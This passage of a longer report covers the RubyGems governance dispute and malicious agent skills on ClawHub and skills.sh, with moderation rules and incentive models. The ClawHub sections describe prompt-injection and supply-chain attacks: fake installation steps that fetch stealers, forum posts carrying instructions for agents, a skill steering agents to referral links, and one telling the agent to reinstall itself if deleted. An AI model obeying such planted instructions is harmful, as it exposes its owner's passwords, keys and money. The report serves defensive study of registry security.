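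Shopify allegedly threatened to stop its funding unless Ruby Central took the code and excluded Arko. The main source for this is Drapper's *Shopify, pulling strings at Ruby Central, forces Bundler and RubyGems takeover*. Drapper, who worked at Shopify until 2022, spoke to about a dozen people involved but relies on anonymous sources for this claim. Arko told Brockmeier he had heard directly that his removal was a condition of corporate sponsorship, and Rodríguez wrote that he had been told something similar about Shopify.

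Ruby Central denies that any sponsor set a deadline or took part in the decision. Jean Boussier, a former Shopify employee, said two ex-colleagues had assured him that the company made no such threat. These denials are hard to reconcile with a public post by Freedom Dumlao, who voted on the removals as a board member. He wrote that the board had less than 24 hours to put controls in place or lose the funding that kept the service running, though he named no sponsor.

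Drapper's sources also point to a meeting at the Rails World conference on 4 and 5 September. After interviewing five people who attended, schneems concluded that the meeting did not cause the removals, because Haught's message about Arko was sent more than a week earlier. This is evidence against a plan made at the conference, but it can't rule out earlier pressure, and schneems is a member of Ruby Central's own committee. Dumlao's post makes it likely that fear of losing money affected the vote, but an ultimatum from Shopify remains unproven.

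### What has happened since

On 17 October 2025, Yukihiro Matsumoto, Ruby's creator, announced that the language's core team would take over the RubyGems and Bundler repositories. Ruby Central continues to manage them jointly with the core team and still runs RubyGems.org. Arko, Emde and Rodríguez all told Brockmeier that nobody had consulted them.

Ruby Central's tone changed in 2026. In March its board acknowledged that it had not engaged the maintainers or the wider community as it should have, and a week later Ruby Central published the incident report, which lists several of the organization's mistakes. In April Ruby Central disclosed that it was in "real financial jeopardy" and had parted with its executive director. It also invited former maintainers to return.

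In *Towards an Amicable Resolution with Ruby Central*, Arko (2026) offered to drop his legal claims if Ruby Central dropped its own, paid his legal costs and stated publicly that he had not harmed the service. They had not settled by the end of July, according to Arko (2026) in *Ruby Central's Destructive Legacy*. By his count, six of the registry's seven operators and five of the seven board members from before the dispute were gone.

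The registry kept working, and other people continued development. *Rails World '26* (Tagwerker, 2026) describes a talk by Jenny Shen, a Shopify developer who is now a RubyGems.org maintainer and helped add cooldowns. In November, *What's New in RubyGems/Bundler 4.1* (Shibata, 2026) announced that the gem command now supported cooldowns too.

### Who had a say in the rules?

Under the old arrangement, the maintainers had collective choice in Ostrom's sense, since they decided by consensus whom to admit. The many people who publish or install gems had no vote. Ruby Central's board chose its own new members and did not publish its minutes. Neither the maintainers nor the board were elected, whereas PyPI's parent foundation has an elected board.

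In June 2026 Ruby Central rewrote its bylaws to limit how many representatives any one company can have. Under the plan in Ruby Central's *Governance*, sponsors and the community will each choose a representative to help shape major decisions, and volunteer committees will do some of the work. The board keeps the final say and its existing members still choose new ones, so users have a voice but can't overrule or replace the board. Ruby Central planned to launch the committees in mid-July. Its undated page *Community::SteeringCommittees* describes all five committees as forming, with application details to come.

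RubyGems did worse on Ostrom's principle on the right to organise. Ostrom had governments in mind, but a body that pays for a registry's servers can override its community in much the same way. Ruby Central set aside the maintainers' rules once they conflicted with what it saw as its duties. The maintainers' right to govern themselves had rested on custom and GitHub permissions, so it lasted only until one owner handed control to someone else. The right was not written into any contract, and no neutral body like Valencia's water court could hear their complaint. Mike McQuaid, who had helped write the governance rules of the package manager Homebrew, tried to mediate but had no power to settle the dispute.

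A non-profit can recognize maintainers without giving them control of everything. It could keep sole authority over its servers and sign an agreement that leaves the code to its maintainers, with a procedure for removing people that applies to both. Haught was working on agreements for the registry's operators when the access changes began. Agent registries face the same choice, which is easier to make before a dispute begins.

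### Leaving for a rival registry

Six of the former maintainers started a rival, gem.coop (2025), on 3 October. It offers every gem on RubyGems.org, and developers can switch by changing one line in a project's settings. In *Bootstrapping gem.coop Governance*, McQuaid argues that the dispute showed the need for a formal, democratic decision process and open finances. He helped the team adapt Homebrew's rules. According to gem.coop, the team's members have also pledged never to take over a project they host.

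The ease of leaving might put little pressure on Ruby Central to treat users well, because downloads are free and it loses almost nothing when users switch. It may even save some bandwidth. Publishers matter more, and few seem to have moved. *Update #6* (Hansen and Rodríguez, 2026) reported 166 sign-ups and 175 namespaces in March 2026, a week after gem.coop let people publish there directly. Publishers have little reason to use only gem.coop while most users look elsewhere, and as long as most gems are published elsewhere, users have little reason to look there first.

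gem.coop depends on the operator it was meant to replace, because most of its catalogue is a live copy of RubyGems.org's. If Ruby Central misses a malicious gem, gem.coop will offer it too. An optional server applies a 48-hour cooldown to copied gems, but most of the checking still happens at RubyGems.org. Skill folders are at least as easy to copy as gems, but a rival skill registry that only copied listings would have the same weakness.

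Ruby Central came under more pressure when workers and sponsors left. It lost people who knew how to run the registry, and some of the money went to the other side of the dispute. *Coming soon* (Perham, 2026) describes a $100,000 fund that Perham, Sidekiq's founder, set up with the gem.coop team. The fund supported eight Ruby maintainers in its first year, and he has promised the same amount again. Ruby Central's new bylaws and its invitation to former maintainers came after these losses, but the losses were not the only cause. Sidekiq had left before the removals, conference income had fallen, and the grants that made up about 62% of the open-source programme's funding were running out.

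The threat of leaving can discipline an operator, but those who leave give up their influence to those who stay. When independent maintainers leave, the registry needs replacements, and large companies are best able to supply them. Shopify rejoined as a sponsor in 2026 and employs one of the registry's current maintainers. Arko noted that two other sponsors, Gusto and Thoughtbot, each employed one of the five board members.

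## ClawHub in 2026: how malicious skills spread in an open registry

ClawHub was only weeks old when attackers arrived in January 2026, whereas RubyGems had long-serving maintainers who knew how to take down a malicious package. ClawHub is a registry of skills for OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent formerly called ClawdBot and Moltbot. People connect OpenClaw to their e-mail, calendars, messaging apps and files so that it can act for them, and an attacker who controls it can reach all of these. Snyk, a security company, found that daily submissions of agent skills rose from under 50 in mid-January to over 500 by early February.

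ClawHub's only restriction on uploading skills was a minimum age for the publisher's GitHub account, according to *ClawHavoc*, a report by the Chinese security company Antiy. Users couldn't report a bad skill on the site until OpenClaw's founder, Peter Steinberger, hurriedly added a way to do so after the attacks had begun.

### A fake installation step

Antiy dates the first malicious skill on ClawHub, a supposed trading bot, to 27 January. Mass uploading began on 31 January, when seven accounts published 386 malicious skills. One account, hightower6eu, published 354 of them. OpenSourceMalware found that all the skills relied on the same server.

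The security company Koi (2026) disclosed the campaign on 1 February and named it ClawHavoc. Koi researcher Oren Yomtov had an OpenClaw agent that regularly installed new skills from ClawHub. He and the agent audited all 2,857 skills then in the registry and found 341 malicious ones, 335 of which used nearly identical tactics.

Most of the skills were disguised as tools that people were already looking for. Koi counted 111 cryptocurrency tools, 57 YouTube utilities, 34 bots for the prediction market Polymarket and 28 supposed updaters for other software. Another 29 had names that resembled ClawHub's. By mid-February the campaign had added fake security scanners.

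The listings looked professional, and Antiy found manuals of 500 to 700 lines, probably written with AI. In a section on prerequisites, the attackers told users to install a helper program before using the skill. On Windows, the program came in a password-protected archive, which antivirus software can't scan. On a Mac, users had to paste in a command that downloaded the program from the attackers' server. The skill itself could therefore consist of ordinary text, with the malware stored elsewhere.

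None of this required a flaw in OpenClaw. Antiy points out that many OpenClaw users are engineers and programmers, who are used to installing extra components to get AI tools working and are less suspicious of a request to do so than of a strange e-mail attachment.

The Mac program was Atomic Stealer, which criminals can rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. It copies saved passwords, browser data, chat logs, documents, server login keys and the contents of more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet. The Windows program could record what the user typed.

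A reviewer who checked only the installation instructions would have found nothing wrong with three of the six skills outside the main campaign. Two of these contained working code for searching Polymarket, with a hidden command that gave the attacker control of the computer whenever someone ran a search. The third worked as a weather tool but also sent away the file in which OpenClaw stores its keys to paid AI services.

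### Why the counts range from 341 to 1,184

Koi's first audit counted 341 malicious skills among the 2,857 then listed on ClawHub, or 12%. Antiy's figure of 1,184, from 5 February, is much higher because Antiy searched the registry's history and included packages that ClawHub had already removed. It may also count several versions of the same skill. By 16 February, Koi had raised its total to 824, and ClawHub had more than 10,700 skills. That would be about 8%, but ClawHub had already removed many of the 824, so malicious skills were a smaller share of what users could still install.

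This share changed from day to day. On 5 February, at least 60 of Antiy's 1,184 packages were still available, about 2% of the 3,498 listings. Unit 42 cites a much higher estimate from the security company Bitdefender, which found malware in about 17% of the skills it analysed from the registry's first few weeks. Each figure may be right for its own date and sample, so none is a general rate for ClawHub.

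A few attackers produced most of the malware. Two accounts published 1,067 (90%) of the 1,184 malicious packages Antiy identified. *MalSkillBench* (2026) examined 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and found that they came from a few large campaigns and mostly reused attack methods familiar from software packages. The high counts therefore reflect how fast a few people could upload more than how honest publishers are in general. A daily upload limit for each new account would have slowed hightower6eu considerably, though an attacker could get around it by preparing more accounts.

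Koi used its report to introduce a tool for checking skills, which gave it a reason to emphasise the danger. But it published the names of all 341 skills, so others can check its count.

### Malicious skills and vulnerable skills

A malicious skill is built to harm its user, while a vulnerable one is well meant but can be exploited. *Technical Report*, Snyk's study of ClawHub (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, 2026), gives an example of the second kind. A skill reads posts from a public forum, and an attacker writes a post containing instructions for AI agents. The agent may obey them even though the skill's publisher did nothing dishonest. Snyk found that 17.7% of ClawHub's skills fetched outside content that could carry such instructions.

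Much larger studies have looked at other registries. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran an automated scanner on skills from skills.rest and skillsmp.com, two sites that gather skills from public GitHub repositories. A month later, *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) searched the same two sites only for malicious skills. *MalSkills* (2026) tested a new detector on seven registries and checked the results by hand. *Red Skills or Blue Skills?* (Hu, Shang and Zhang, 2026) instead collected the safety labels that ClawHub displayed.

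| Study | Registries and date | Skills examined | Flagged automatically | Confirmed malicious by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Agent Skills in the Wild* | skills.rest and skillsmp.com, December 2025 | 31,132 | 8,126 (26.1%) | Not checked one by one |
| *Do Not Mention This to the User* | skills.rest and skillsmp.com, January 2026 | 98,380 | 4,287 (4.4%) | 157 (0.16%) |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | ClawHub, February 2026 | 3,984 | 534 (13.4%) | 76 (1.9%) |
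| Hu and colleagues | ClawHub, up to 18 March 2026 | 26,502 | Over 30% | Not checked one by one |
| *MalSkills* | Seven registries, by March 2026 | About 150,000 | 620 (0.4%) | 400 (0.27%) |

The 26.1% in the first row covers more than malware. *Agent Skills in the Wild* uses "vulnerability" for malicious code, careless code and patterns that could enable harm, such as access to more files than a skill needs, and its scanner can't reliably tell these apart. The scanner flagged more than two-thirds of the skills made for security testing, partly because such tools are designed to do things that look dangerous. The study also reports that 5.2% of skills had serious patterns "strongly suggesting malicious intent".

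The second study suggests that this inference was too quick. Liu, Chen and colleagues first searched the skills' text and code for suspicious patterns, which left 4,287 candidates. They then ran each candidate in a sealed environment containing fake passwords, and 762 did something suspicious, such as contacting an undocumented address. Two researchers examined each of these and had to agree before calling it malicious. Most of the skills they excluded were legitimate tools, such as password managers. The remaining 157 were 0.16% of all the skills, about a thirtieth of the 5.2% in the earlier study. One attacker, who imitated well-known brands, had made more than half of them.

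Liu, Chen and colleagues call their count of 157 malicious skills a lower bound, because they ran each skill for no more than 60 seconds at a time. When they rechecked 413 of the unconfirmed candidates, 1.9% were attacks they had missed. If that rate held for all the unconfirmed candidates, about 80 more skills would be malicious, bringing the total to only 0.24%. But 93% of the rechecked skills contained triggers that had not gone off during the test, so nobody knows what some of them would have done. The *MalSkills* result of 0.27% is similar, although it also depends on what the detector flagged.

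Snyk's count of 76 is a minimum for a different reason. Its researchers did not have time to review every skill their scanner flagged, which also explains why the count is so far below Koi's 341, even though Snyk examined more skills in the same week.

The labels Hu and colleagues collected came mostly from antivirus scans and a language model's judgement. Only about 600 of the more than 9,000 skills labelled suspicious or malicious had a label describing the specific risk. Many of the publishers with the most flagged skills were companies or organisations that meant no harm, but their skills ran commands or contacted outside services. The 30% is therefore best understood as the share of skills that needed a closer look.

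Together, the studies suggest that malicious skills usually make up well under 1% of a large registry, but that one campaign can push the share above 10% for a few days. Vulnerable skills are much more common and usually result from mistakes, so asking publishers to fix them would do more good than banning the publishers.

### What came after the first clean-up

ClawHub removed most of the ClawHavoc skills and began having new skills scanned. Even so, Unit 42 found five malicious skills that were available between February and May. Two of them, published on 17 May, repeated ClawHavoc's fake installation step almost exactly, but with new malware and a new server.

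A third skill, omnicogg, contained 22 megabytes of filler, which made the file larger than many scanners will process. Cohen (2026) described it in *Anatomy of a Deception* on 6 March, but ClawHub still offered it in mid-May. OpenClaw deleted all five skills and banned their publishers after Unit 42 reported them. Snyk had found a similar problem in February. Eight of the 76 skills it had confirmed as malicious were still available, including some that other researchers had already written about. Outsiders were watching the registry closely, but their published findings did not reliably lead to removals.

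The remaining two skills made money without stealing passwords. One offered advice on banks, brokers and cryptocurrency exchanges to users in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore, and told the agent to always recommend them through the publisher's referral links. The product list was on the publisher's server, so the publisher could change the advice after installation. The other had agents pool their owners' cryptocurrency to launch a new token, which the operator would buy first at the lowest price. Antivirus software has little to detect in either case, because the agent is following the skill's instructions. The advice skill is also hard to classify, since many honest websites earn commissions. A registry has to decide whether publishers must disclose commissions before a scanner or reviewer can enforce such a rule.

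In May, the software company JFrog (2026) reported 969 malicious agent skills that could do serious harm. Estimating how common such skills are requires knowing how many skills JFrog examined and where. JFrog also counted about 177,000 new malicious packages across software registries over the past year, so skills were still a small part of the problem.

Attackers have continued to adapt. In October, VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) drew on 35,878 skills submitted to the malware-scanning service. People may be more likely to submit skills they already distrust, so the collection is better for studying attack methods than for estimating how common they are.

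### Clean skills that changed later

The largest campaign of the summer targeted users of Paperclip and Browser Use, two popular AI tools, through skills.sh, a registry run by Vercel. According to Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain*, the attacker created a GitHub organisation on 2 July with a name close to Paperclip's and copied the real project, including its skills. The copies were on skills.sh by 5 July. They were still harmless then, and one already showed 2,264 installs.

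On 11 July the attacker added malicious installation instructions to a secondary file, which the agent would open only when it needed to install or start Paperclip. The main files still described legitimate tasks. Some of the skills also directed the agent to another skill in the family, so a skill could lead to the malware without containing the malicious command. The program the agent then downloaded searched more than 100 places on the computer for passwords and keys.

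The altered skills were eighth on the registry's list of trending skills that same day. By 2 August their counters showed more than 1.7 million installs in total. Those installs may have come from fewer people, because one person could install several of the skills, or the same skill several times, and Zenity Labs doesn't know how many people were affected. Vercel and GitHub removed the skills within 12 hours of Zenity's report.

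The same attacker published two malicious packages on PyPI that July. Outside researchers caught one in under two hours and the other within an hour, while the altered skills stayed up for about three weeks. Fewer people were checking new skills than new PyPI packages, and anyone who checked the Paperclip copies in the first week of July would have had no reason to object to them. A waiting period that began when a skill was first listed would have helped little. The waiting period would have to restart after every change, including changes to secondary files.

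In a separate case, Zenity (2026) described a malicious skill that went undetected for several months, collected more than 250,000 installs and entered the top 150 of a popular registry. It also found one that told the agent to reinstall it if anyone deleted it. Zenity discovered these skills by running them in a contained environment with fake passwords, and launched a free service that tests skills the same way for others.

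### The resources that attackers used up

The ClawHavoc campaign used up reviewers' time. Snyk found that at least one attacker had generated more than 40 skills with a program, so each extra skill took almost no effort to make, but somebody still had to decide whether to remove it. Reviewers can delete near-identical copies together, but only after recognising them as copies. The campaign also took plain names such as "updater" and filled the search results with dozens of similar YouTube and cryptocurrency tools, leaving fewer names and less space in the results for legitimate ones.

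Other attacks targeted search rankings directly. In March, the security company Silverfort showed that anyone could raise a skill's download count on ClawHub without logging in, as often as they liked. VPNCentral's *ClawHub flaw let attackers fake download counts* reports that Silverfort used this flaw to put a test skill first in its category, ahead of the honest skills there. People and agents in more than 50 cities then ran the test skill about 3,900 times in six days.

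The Paperclip copies depended mainly on trust. They relied on a real project's reputation, and the installs they gained while harmless made them look safer after they became dangerous. The financial adviser exploited users' trust in their own agents.

### Why downloads and stars misled users

Download counts are unreliable even when nobody fakes them. JFrog notes that one company's automated system can fetch the same package thousands of times a day. Hu and colleagues report that most ClawHub skills had only 30 to 60 downloads in March, so a little automated traffic could make a skill look unusually popular.

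Malicious skills often had more downloads than legitimate ones. The 60 packages that Antiy found still available in February had 14,285 downloads in total, an average of 238 each. The attackers may have inflated these numbers, and researchers probably made some of the downloads. Either way, a user who chose the more popular of two similar skills could easily have picked the malware.

Stars are also weak evidence of safety, because they reflect whether a skill seemed useful. The Polymarket tools with the hidden command did search Polymarket, so a satisfied user could have starred them in good faith while the attacker was using their computer. Stars from a few extra accounts would also be enough to make a skill stand out, since most ClawHub listings had neither a star nor a comment in Xiong and Zhang's June count.

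Both measures also apply to the whole listing, so they carry over when the publisher changes the files. Before installing a skill, a user needs to know whether anyone competent has inspected that version. The 1.7 million installs of the Paperclip skills did not show this, since most could have come from agents that never looked beyond the first file.

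## ClawHub's rules: reports, holds, warnings, bans and appeals

Downloads and stars are poor evidence of safety, so ClawHub's users depend on someone taking bad listings down. In early February 2026, this was largely up to the users. Under OpenClaw's rules of 2 February, anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish, and any signed-in user could report a skill if they gave a reason. ClawHub automatically hid a skill once more than three people had reported it. Each user could have up to 20 reports open at a time. Moderators could restore a hidden skill, delete it or ban its publisher. Users could ask on Discord, a chat service, to become moderators.

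This system could act when no staff were available, which was useful in the week of ClawHavoc, but it was easy to abuse. The one-week minimum applied only to publishing, so someone with four new accounts could hide 20 of a competitor's skills at once, until a moderator stepped in. PyPI avoids this problem by acting automatically only when at least one reporter is a trusted researcher. The threshold also did little about malware that few people had noticed, because few listings attracted enough attention to make four separate reports likely.

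By 25 November, the rules in OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety* relied much more on scanners and staff.

| | February 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | Any signed-in user, with a reason and at most 20 open reports | Any signed-in user, for unsafe or misleading listings |
| What hides a listing | More than three separate reports | A severe scan finding, a policy problem or a staff decision |
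| Warning | None described | Automatic, after a daily check of publishers |
| Ban | Imposed by moderators | Imposed by staff, or automatically in some cases |
| Appeal | None described | Online form |
| Disputes over names | None described | Separate claims process |

OpenClaw no longer publishes how many reports will hide a skill, or a cap on open reports, though ClawHub's software may still use such limits.

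### From a report to an appeal

Users can report a skill that asks for a password its listing doesn't mention. OpenClaw's other listed reasons for a report include suspicious installation instructions and impersonation. Copyright complaints go through a separate form, and OpenClaw's staff review them by hand. A user who finds a security flaw in a well-meant skill has to tell the publisher, because ClawHub doesn't repair other people's code. The rules include no next step if the publisher never answers.

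Staff who confirm a report can hide the skill in the same step. Their guide is itself an agent skill, so a moderator can have an AI agent carry out the commands. In the August 2026 version, which the skills site Tessl lists as *clawhub-moderation*, the agent must normally show each command and ask for confirmation, and it needs a reason for any ban, removal or restoration. Tessl's listing carries a scanner's high-risk label, although the skill is a legitimate administrator's tool.

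A moderation hold can begin without a report. In May, ClawHub's *Security + Moderation* described how one of the registry's scanners could trigger a hold. The scanner searches uploaded files for malicious patterns without running them. If it judged a skill malicious, ClawHub automatically put the publisher on hold, which hid all of their skills and anything they uploaded later. A "suspicious" finding from this scanner was not enough. The November rules are less specific and allow a hold on either a publisher or a single listing.

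The attacks on npm are a reason to prefer the narrower hold, since the publisher may be a victim too. Staff can also withdraw one version of a skill and leave the last safe version in place.

The owner of a hidden listing can still see it, along with an explanation of what needs to change. If a scanner has blocked a version, the owner can download the results, fix the problem and upload the skill again under a new version number, which may be all an honest publisher needs to do.

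ClawHub now also checks every publisher daily for signs of abuse. A publisher who reaches the threshold for a possible ban can receive an automatic warning with a deadline. If they are still over the threshold at the next check after the deadline, ClawHub may act against the account automatically. Weaker signals don't lead to automatic action. OpenClaw's rules of 25 June included neither the daily check nor the warning, so OpenClaw added both to its published rules within the next five months.

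OpenClaw doesn't publish the threshold, the length of the deadline or the exact signals, but its *Acceptable Usage*, from June, suggests what the signals might be. It bans flooding the registry with near-identical listings, faking downloads or stars, and repeatedly uploading blocked content without fixing it. A publisher can correct some of this before a deadline, for example by deleting duplicates, so a warning makes sense. OpenClaw also wrote in June that a signal doesn't prove abuse and only helps it decide what to review. Under the newer rule, however, a publisher who misses the warning could lose their account before anyone at ClawHub has looked at the case.

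A ban hides a publisher's skills, deletes their comments and cancels the tokens that let their programs use ClawHub. In May, bans did not affect plugins. A proposed change to ClawHub's code, *fix* (vyctorbrzezowski, 2026), would hide a banned person's own plugins but leave those that belong to an organisation. An automated reviewer confirmed the gap and left the policy decision to the maintainers. The August staff guide still mentions only skills and comments as things a ban removes.

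Moderators have been able to impose bans since February, but only administrators can lift a ban or a hold, so a moderator who bans someone by mistake needs an administrator to reverse it. The guide also includes a command for correcting automatic bans, so OpenClaw had either found mistakes or expected some.

The way to appeal a ban changed quickly. In early May, OpenClaw told banned publishers to contact the maintainers through the project's usual support channel. OpenClaw's rules of 24 May gave an e-mail address, and by 14 June ClawHub's rules had an appeal form for people who couldn't sign in because of a ban. This is an improvement for someone who has lost access by mistake. But appeals still go to the organisation that imposed the ban, and the rules set no deadline for a reply.

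### Twenty-three plugins under official names

In June 2026 the security company Manifold Security found 23 ClawHub plugins whose prefix, @openclaw or @clawhub, made them look official although they belonged to unrelated accounts. One was called @openclaw/security-gate. *Scope Squatting on ClawHub Exposes AI Supply Chain Risks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that ClawHub had 1,508 plugins at the time, 557 of them with an owner's prefix. Manifold reviewed all 23 plugins by hand and found no malicious code, but several could make payments or export an agent's settings, and users might have trusted them with this access because of the name.

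ClawHub already had a rule against this. OpenClaw's documentation stated in May that ClawHub would reject any plugin whose prefix didn't match its owner. But Help Net Security's *23 ClawHub plugins squatting official scopes expose AI registry security gaps* reports that ClawHub had not reserved the official prefixes for every plugin already in the registry. The rule didn't fix names taken earlier because it was checked only at upload.

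Manifold reported the problem on 17 June. By 19 June, ClawHub had unlisted all 23 plugins and added a formal process for disputes over names, according to HEAL Security. The report was well documented and came from a security company, and an ordinary user might have had more trouble getting attention.

Under the new process described in OpenClaw's *Org and Namespace Claims*, a person or organisation that believes someone else holds its name files a public request on GitHub. Useful evidence includes control of an official website, or of the same name on npm or PyPI. Claimants can ask for a private channel to share confidential evidence. ClawHub's staff weigh the evidence against the name's existing use, the security risk and the effect on users. They may transfer or reserve the name, rename or hide the listing, set up a redirect, ask for more proof or refuse the request.

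PyPI's rule for abandoned names sets firmer conditions, such as a year without a release. ClawHub's staff have more discretion, which helps with impersonation because a fake can be active and recently updated. That discretion also makes decisions harder to predict, and the process doesn't guarantee the current owner a hearing. Requests are public, which partly makes up for this because anyone can check the evidence and point out a false claim.

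### How graduated the penalties are

ClawHub's penalties range from hiding one version to banning the publisher, and OpenClaw reserves bans for "repeat or severe offenders". These penalties resemble Ostrom's graduated sanctions, but OpenClaw doesn't guarantee a warning before it penalizes obvious abuse. This exception is necessary because a warning with a deadline would have given ClawHavoc's attackers more time to steal passwords.

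The bigger difference from Ostrom's cases is that publishers don't choose who judges them. Valencia's farmers elected their judges, but on ClawHub scanners and staff make the decisions. A publisher can appeal against a ban, and anyone with evidence can claim a name, but the rules provide no appeal for a user whose report staff reject. The February invitation to become a volunteer moderator was closer to Ostrom's idea of monitoring by users.

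ClawHub's penalties are also less visible than a fine on an irrigator in Valencia. ClawHub records staff actions in internal logs, and its rules don't provide for publishing decisions. An automatic warning may correct the behaviour of the publisher who receives it, but it can't reassure other publishers that the rules are being enforced. Publishing anonymised decisions would help reassure them and let them see whether ClawHub treats similar cases alike.

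### Cheap pseudonyms

Penalties can increase with each offence only if the offender keeps the same name. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) models what happens when people can change names freely. Players meet in random pairs, and each decides whether to cooperate. If both cooperate, each gets 1 point. If only one cooperates, that player loses 1 and the other gets 2. If neither cooperates, both get nothing. Everyone can see what each name has done, but not who is using it.

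With permanent names, players can cooperate with everyone except recent cheats, so they have no incentive to cheat. With free name changes, a cheat can take the 2 points and return as a newcomer with a clean record. Players could deter this by all refusing to cooperate as soon as anyone cheats, but then one malicious player or one honest mistake would end cooperation for everyone.

A more robust solution is to make newcomers "pay their dues". Established players sometimes cheat newcomers, who have to cooperate anyway. Suppose newcomers replace a tenth of the players each round. Cheating another established player brings 1 extra point now. A cheat who then changes names has a 90% chance of still being in the game next round, but as a newcomer. If established players always cheated newcomers, a newcomer would be 1.9 points worse off on average, because nine times out of ten they would meet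 an established player and lose 2 points, and otherwise they would miss the chance to gain 1 by cheating another newcomer. To cancel the gain from cheating and changing names, established players therefore have to cheat newcomers about 58% of the time, since 0.9 × 1.9 × 0.58 is roughly 1.

Under these dues, the players together earn about 5% less than they would with full cooperation, and most of the newcomers subject to the dues have done nothing wrong. Friedman and Resnick prove that, in a large group where mistakes sometimes happen, no other stable arrangement does much better. Some distrust of newcomers is therefore unavoidable when people can change names freely.

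ClawHub's one-week minimum is a very light requirement of this kind. Stronger versions would limit a new publisher's daily uploads, rank their skills lower or keep them hidden until a person has reviewed them, but all of these would make ClawHub less attractive to honest newcomers. Publishers can also fake a record of good behaviour. According to GitHub, OpenClaw's maintainers have seen people copy others' proposed code changes, a way of manipulating a contribution history. The Paperclip copies on skills.sh also started out harmless.

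Friedman and Resnick consider charging for each new name, which lets everyone trust newcomers immediately. But a fee high enough to deter a rich cheat can keep out an honest person with little money. Another option is a deposit that people lose if they misbehave, but Friedman and Resnick saw a drawback in needing a central authority to judge misconduct. ClawHub already has such an authority, so a refundable deposit would be practical there. Wrongful bans would then cost publishers money, so an independent appeal would matter more.

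They also propose a pseudonym that each person can get only once per community. A trusted intermediary checks who the person is and then signs the new pseudonym without seeing it, as someone could sign a letter through a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper. The intermediary knows who already has a pseudonym but not which one, so people keep their privacy and a banned publisher can't get a second trusted name. It would be difficult for ClawHub to find an intermediary that can verify publishers around the world and that those publishers are willing to trust.

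### What a new account would have to cost

The model assumes that most players want to stay in the game. An attacker who plans one theft may not care about a good name, so the threat of a ban works only through the cost of another account. Let p be the chance that ClawHub catches the attacker before they gain anything, c the cost of a new account, and g the gain from a successful attack. The ban deters the attacker only if the expected loss is greater than the expected gain:

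p·c > (1 − p)·g

Rearranging this gives p > g / (g + c). Suppose a successful attack is worth $1,000.

| Cost of a new account | ClawHub must catch more than |
|---|---|
| $20 | 98% of attacks |
| $100 | 91% |
| $500 | 67% |
| $1,000 | 50% |

In this illustrative example, a ban does little to deter attackers when accounts are cheap. If an account costs $20, an attacker caught nine times out of ten still makes an average profit of $82 per attempt, but at $500 the same attacker loses an average of $350.

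The formula assumes that a successful attacker keeps the account. If ClawHub always bans the account afterwards, the attacker has to pay for a new one whether or not the attack is caught, and the required detection rate falls to 50% when an account costs $500. At $20 it remains 98%. The required rate rises with the amount an attacker can steal. If one theft from a cryptocurrency wallet brought in $100,000, ClawHub would have to catch more than 99% of attacks even with $500 accounts.

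Few hobbyists would pay $500 to publish a free skill, even as a deposit, and attackers who steal established accounts would avoid the charge. A moderate deposit could still discourage spam and other abuse that earns little per account. ClawHub has to rely mainly on catching password-stealing skills before anyone installs them. Bans still protect users by removing an attacker's other skills from the catalogue, even when the attacker soon returns.

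### The OpenClaw Foundation

The OpenClaw Foundation, a US non-profit, has overseen OpenClaw since July 2026. Dave Morin chairs it, according to the conference organiser AI Engineer. In its launch announcement, OpenClaw introduced ten full-time employees, six in engineering and four in operations, but did not list a full board. Peter Steinberger, OpenClaw's founder, now works at OpenAI and "keeps making the calls, especially the technical ones".

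The University of Michigan is the largest donor. OpenAI, Offline Holdings and Lobster Computer Company are the other major donors the Foundation has named. OpenAI has promised to support OpenClaw's independence, but it also employs Steinberger and funds a team he leads there. Tencent, the Chinese technology company, has added full-time maintainers for security, stability and ClawHub. Red Hat, a software company, has described itself as a founding member, while Watt (2026) calls it a sponsor in *Red Hat sponsors the OpenClaw Foundation to advance an open future*. The announcement doesn't mention any voting rights for members or sponsors.

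It doesn't mention elected seats or a vote for them either. Publishers and users can report listings, appeal, comment on public requests and propose changes to the code, as vyctorbrzezowski did, but the maintainers decide which changes to accept. The Foundation has set up councils on agent identity, agent profiles, testing and use by companies, but has not announced one on ClawHub's rules. ClawHub therefore falls short of Ostrom's principle of collective choice, and by Garrido-Merchán's standard it is not fully a commons.

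The Foundation, whose stated purpose is to keep OpenClaw open, does give ClawHub the paid staff it lacked in February. Steinberger's authority also makes it fairly clear who decides, whereas at RubyGems the maintainers and the funder each thought they were in charge of the code. But clear authority protects publishers only if the people who hold it use it well. An elected seat for publishers and another for users would be a modest first step, though ClawHub would need to stop one person from voting through many accounts.

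### Ruan's audit of April 2026

Ruan tried to measure how much of a governing system OpenClaw had in April, before most of these changes. Ruan divided governance into 16 areas, based on Parsons's sociology, and asked whether each had any infrastructure, whether it operated, whether it coordinated with the other areas, and whether it rested on shared values. Using public documents, Ruan found at most 19% of the resulting 64 functions in place, or about 12. Stricter or looser judgements gave figures between 17% and 30%.

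Enforcement scored two out of four because OpenClaw had the tools and was using them. Ruan found no coordination between any of the 16 areas. Ruan also criticised enforcement that could only show or hide a skill, because it couldn't deter publishers without excluding them. The paper calls for warnings and temporary limits before removal, and for an appeals body whose decisions would guide later cases.

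The 19% is a rough measure of the whole OpenClaw ecosystem, including Moltbook, a social network for agents, and not of ClawHub alone. All 64 functions count equally, although a working appeals process surely matters more to a publisher than some of the others. Anything OpenClaw did without documenting it publicly counted as missing. Ruan, the sole author, is affiliated with the NetX Foundation and recommends blockchain identities and deposits that owners would lose if their agents misbehaved. Readers can accept the diagnosis but reject this remedy, since a registry can issue warnings and hear appeals without a blockchain.

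OpenClaw would probably score higher in a new audit. Since April it has added automatic warnings, an appeal form, a process for disputed names and a foundation with paid staff. These changes partly address Ruan's criticism of all-or-nothing enforcement. Publishers and users still have no binding vote on the rules, and ClawHub has no independent appeals body or published record of past decisions.

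## Automated scanning of skills: the record at skills.sh and ClawHub

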